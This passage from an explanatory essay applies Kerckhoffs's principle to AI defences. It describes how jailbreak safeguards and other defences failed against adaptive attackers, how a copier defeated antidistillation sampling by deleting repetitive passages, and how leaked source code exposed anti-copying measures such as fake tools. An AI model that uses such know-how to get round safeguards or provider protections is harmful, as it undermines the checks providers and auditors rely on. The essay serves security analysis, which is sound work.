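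Random choice can also save time. A program that checks a password bit by bit and stops at the first error is fast, but its running time reveals how much of the guess was correct. Checking every bit hides this but is slow. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues found that choosing randomly between ways of checking gave a good compromise between speed and leakage.

### Whether to keep the design secret

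These games assume that the opponent knows every channel and lacks only the outcome of the random choice. This follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle for military ciphers that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For the robot's light, the key is today's scheme. For the guard, it is today's placement, which must stay hidden even though the guard can publish the 75% figure.

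Some security engineers reply that secrecy still makes attacks harder and gives the defender more time. Experiments in machine learning provide some evidence for this. Huang and colleagues' transfer attacks were weaker when the attacker did not know how the target had been trained, and Lugoloobi and colleagues had to retrain the classifier that recognised web-browsing models before it was of much use on unfamiliar software.

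Delaying an attacker can help if the target keeps changing. If each weekly update again has a 5% chance of removing a weakness, the weakness has only about a 60% chance of surviving a ten-week delay. But the delay may be short if the attacker only has to collect new examples, as with the browsing classifier.

The evidence for Kerckhoffs's principle comes mainly from defences that failed when attackers adapted to them. Libon and colleagues list several, including protection against adversarial examples, image changes meant to stop AI models from imitating artists, and safeguards against jailbreaks. All had passed tests against attackers who did not adapt. Antidistillation sampling may be another case, and the copier who deleted repetitive passages didn't even need to know how the defence worked.

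Designs are also hard to keep secret. In March 2026, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed two of the company's measures against copying. One silently added fake tools to the model's instructions, and the other summarised the model's reasoning between tool calls. A system's behaviour can also reveal its design. Chen and colleagues' classifier, for example, recognised training algorithms from agents' actions.

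Some common examples of useful secrecy are really cases of closing a channel. Many providers have stopped returning token probabilities because copiers could exploit them. Beginning with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets users write the start of a model's reply, which would also block the trick of starting every reply with "First". These restrictions work even if everyone knows about them, so they are compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. However, they also take the features away from customers who used them honestly.

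Secrecy about the defence itself has a different drawback. Libon and colleagues warn that if a provider does not say which attackers a defence is meant to stop, neither its customers nor outside auditors can tell whether the defence would stop a stronger attacker. The provider may also deceive itself and stop looking for a better defence.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything but its key is public, is hard to apply to a learned policy. A company can replace a stolen key in seconds, but it has to retrain the robot to replace a policy. The company also can't keep the policy entirely secret, because every delivery reveals some of it. It can still make the robot's random choices unpredictable and test the robot against people who have its full design and a long recording. If the robot passes, keeping the design private as well may give the company extra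 time with few drawbacks.
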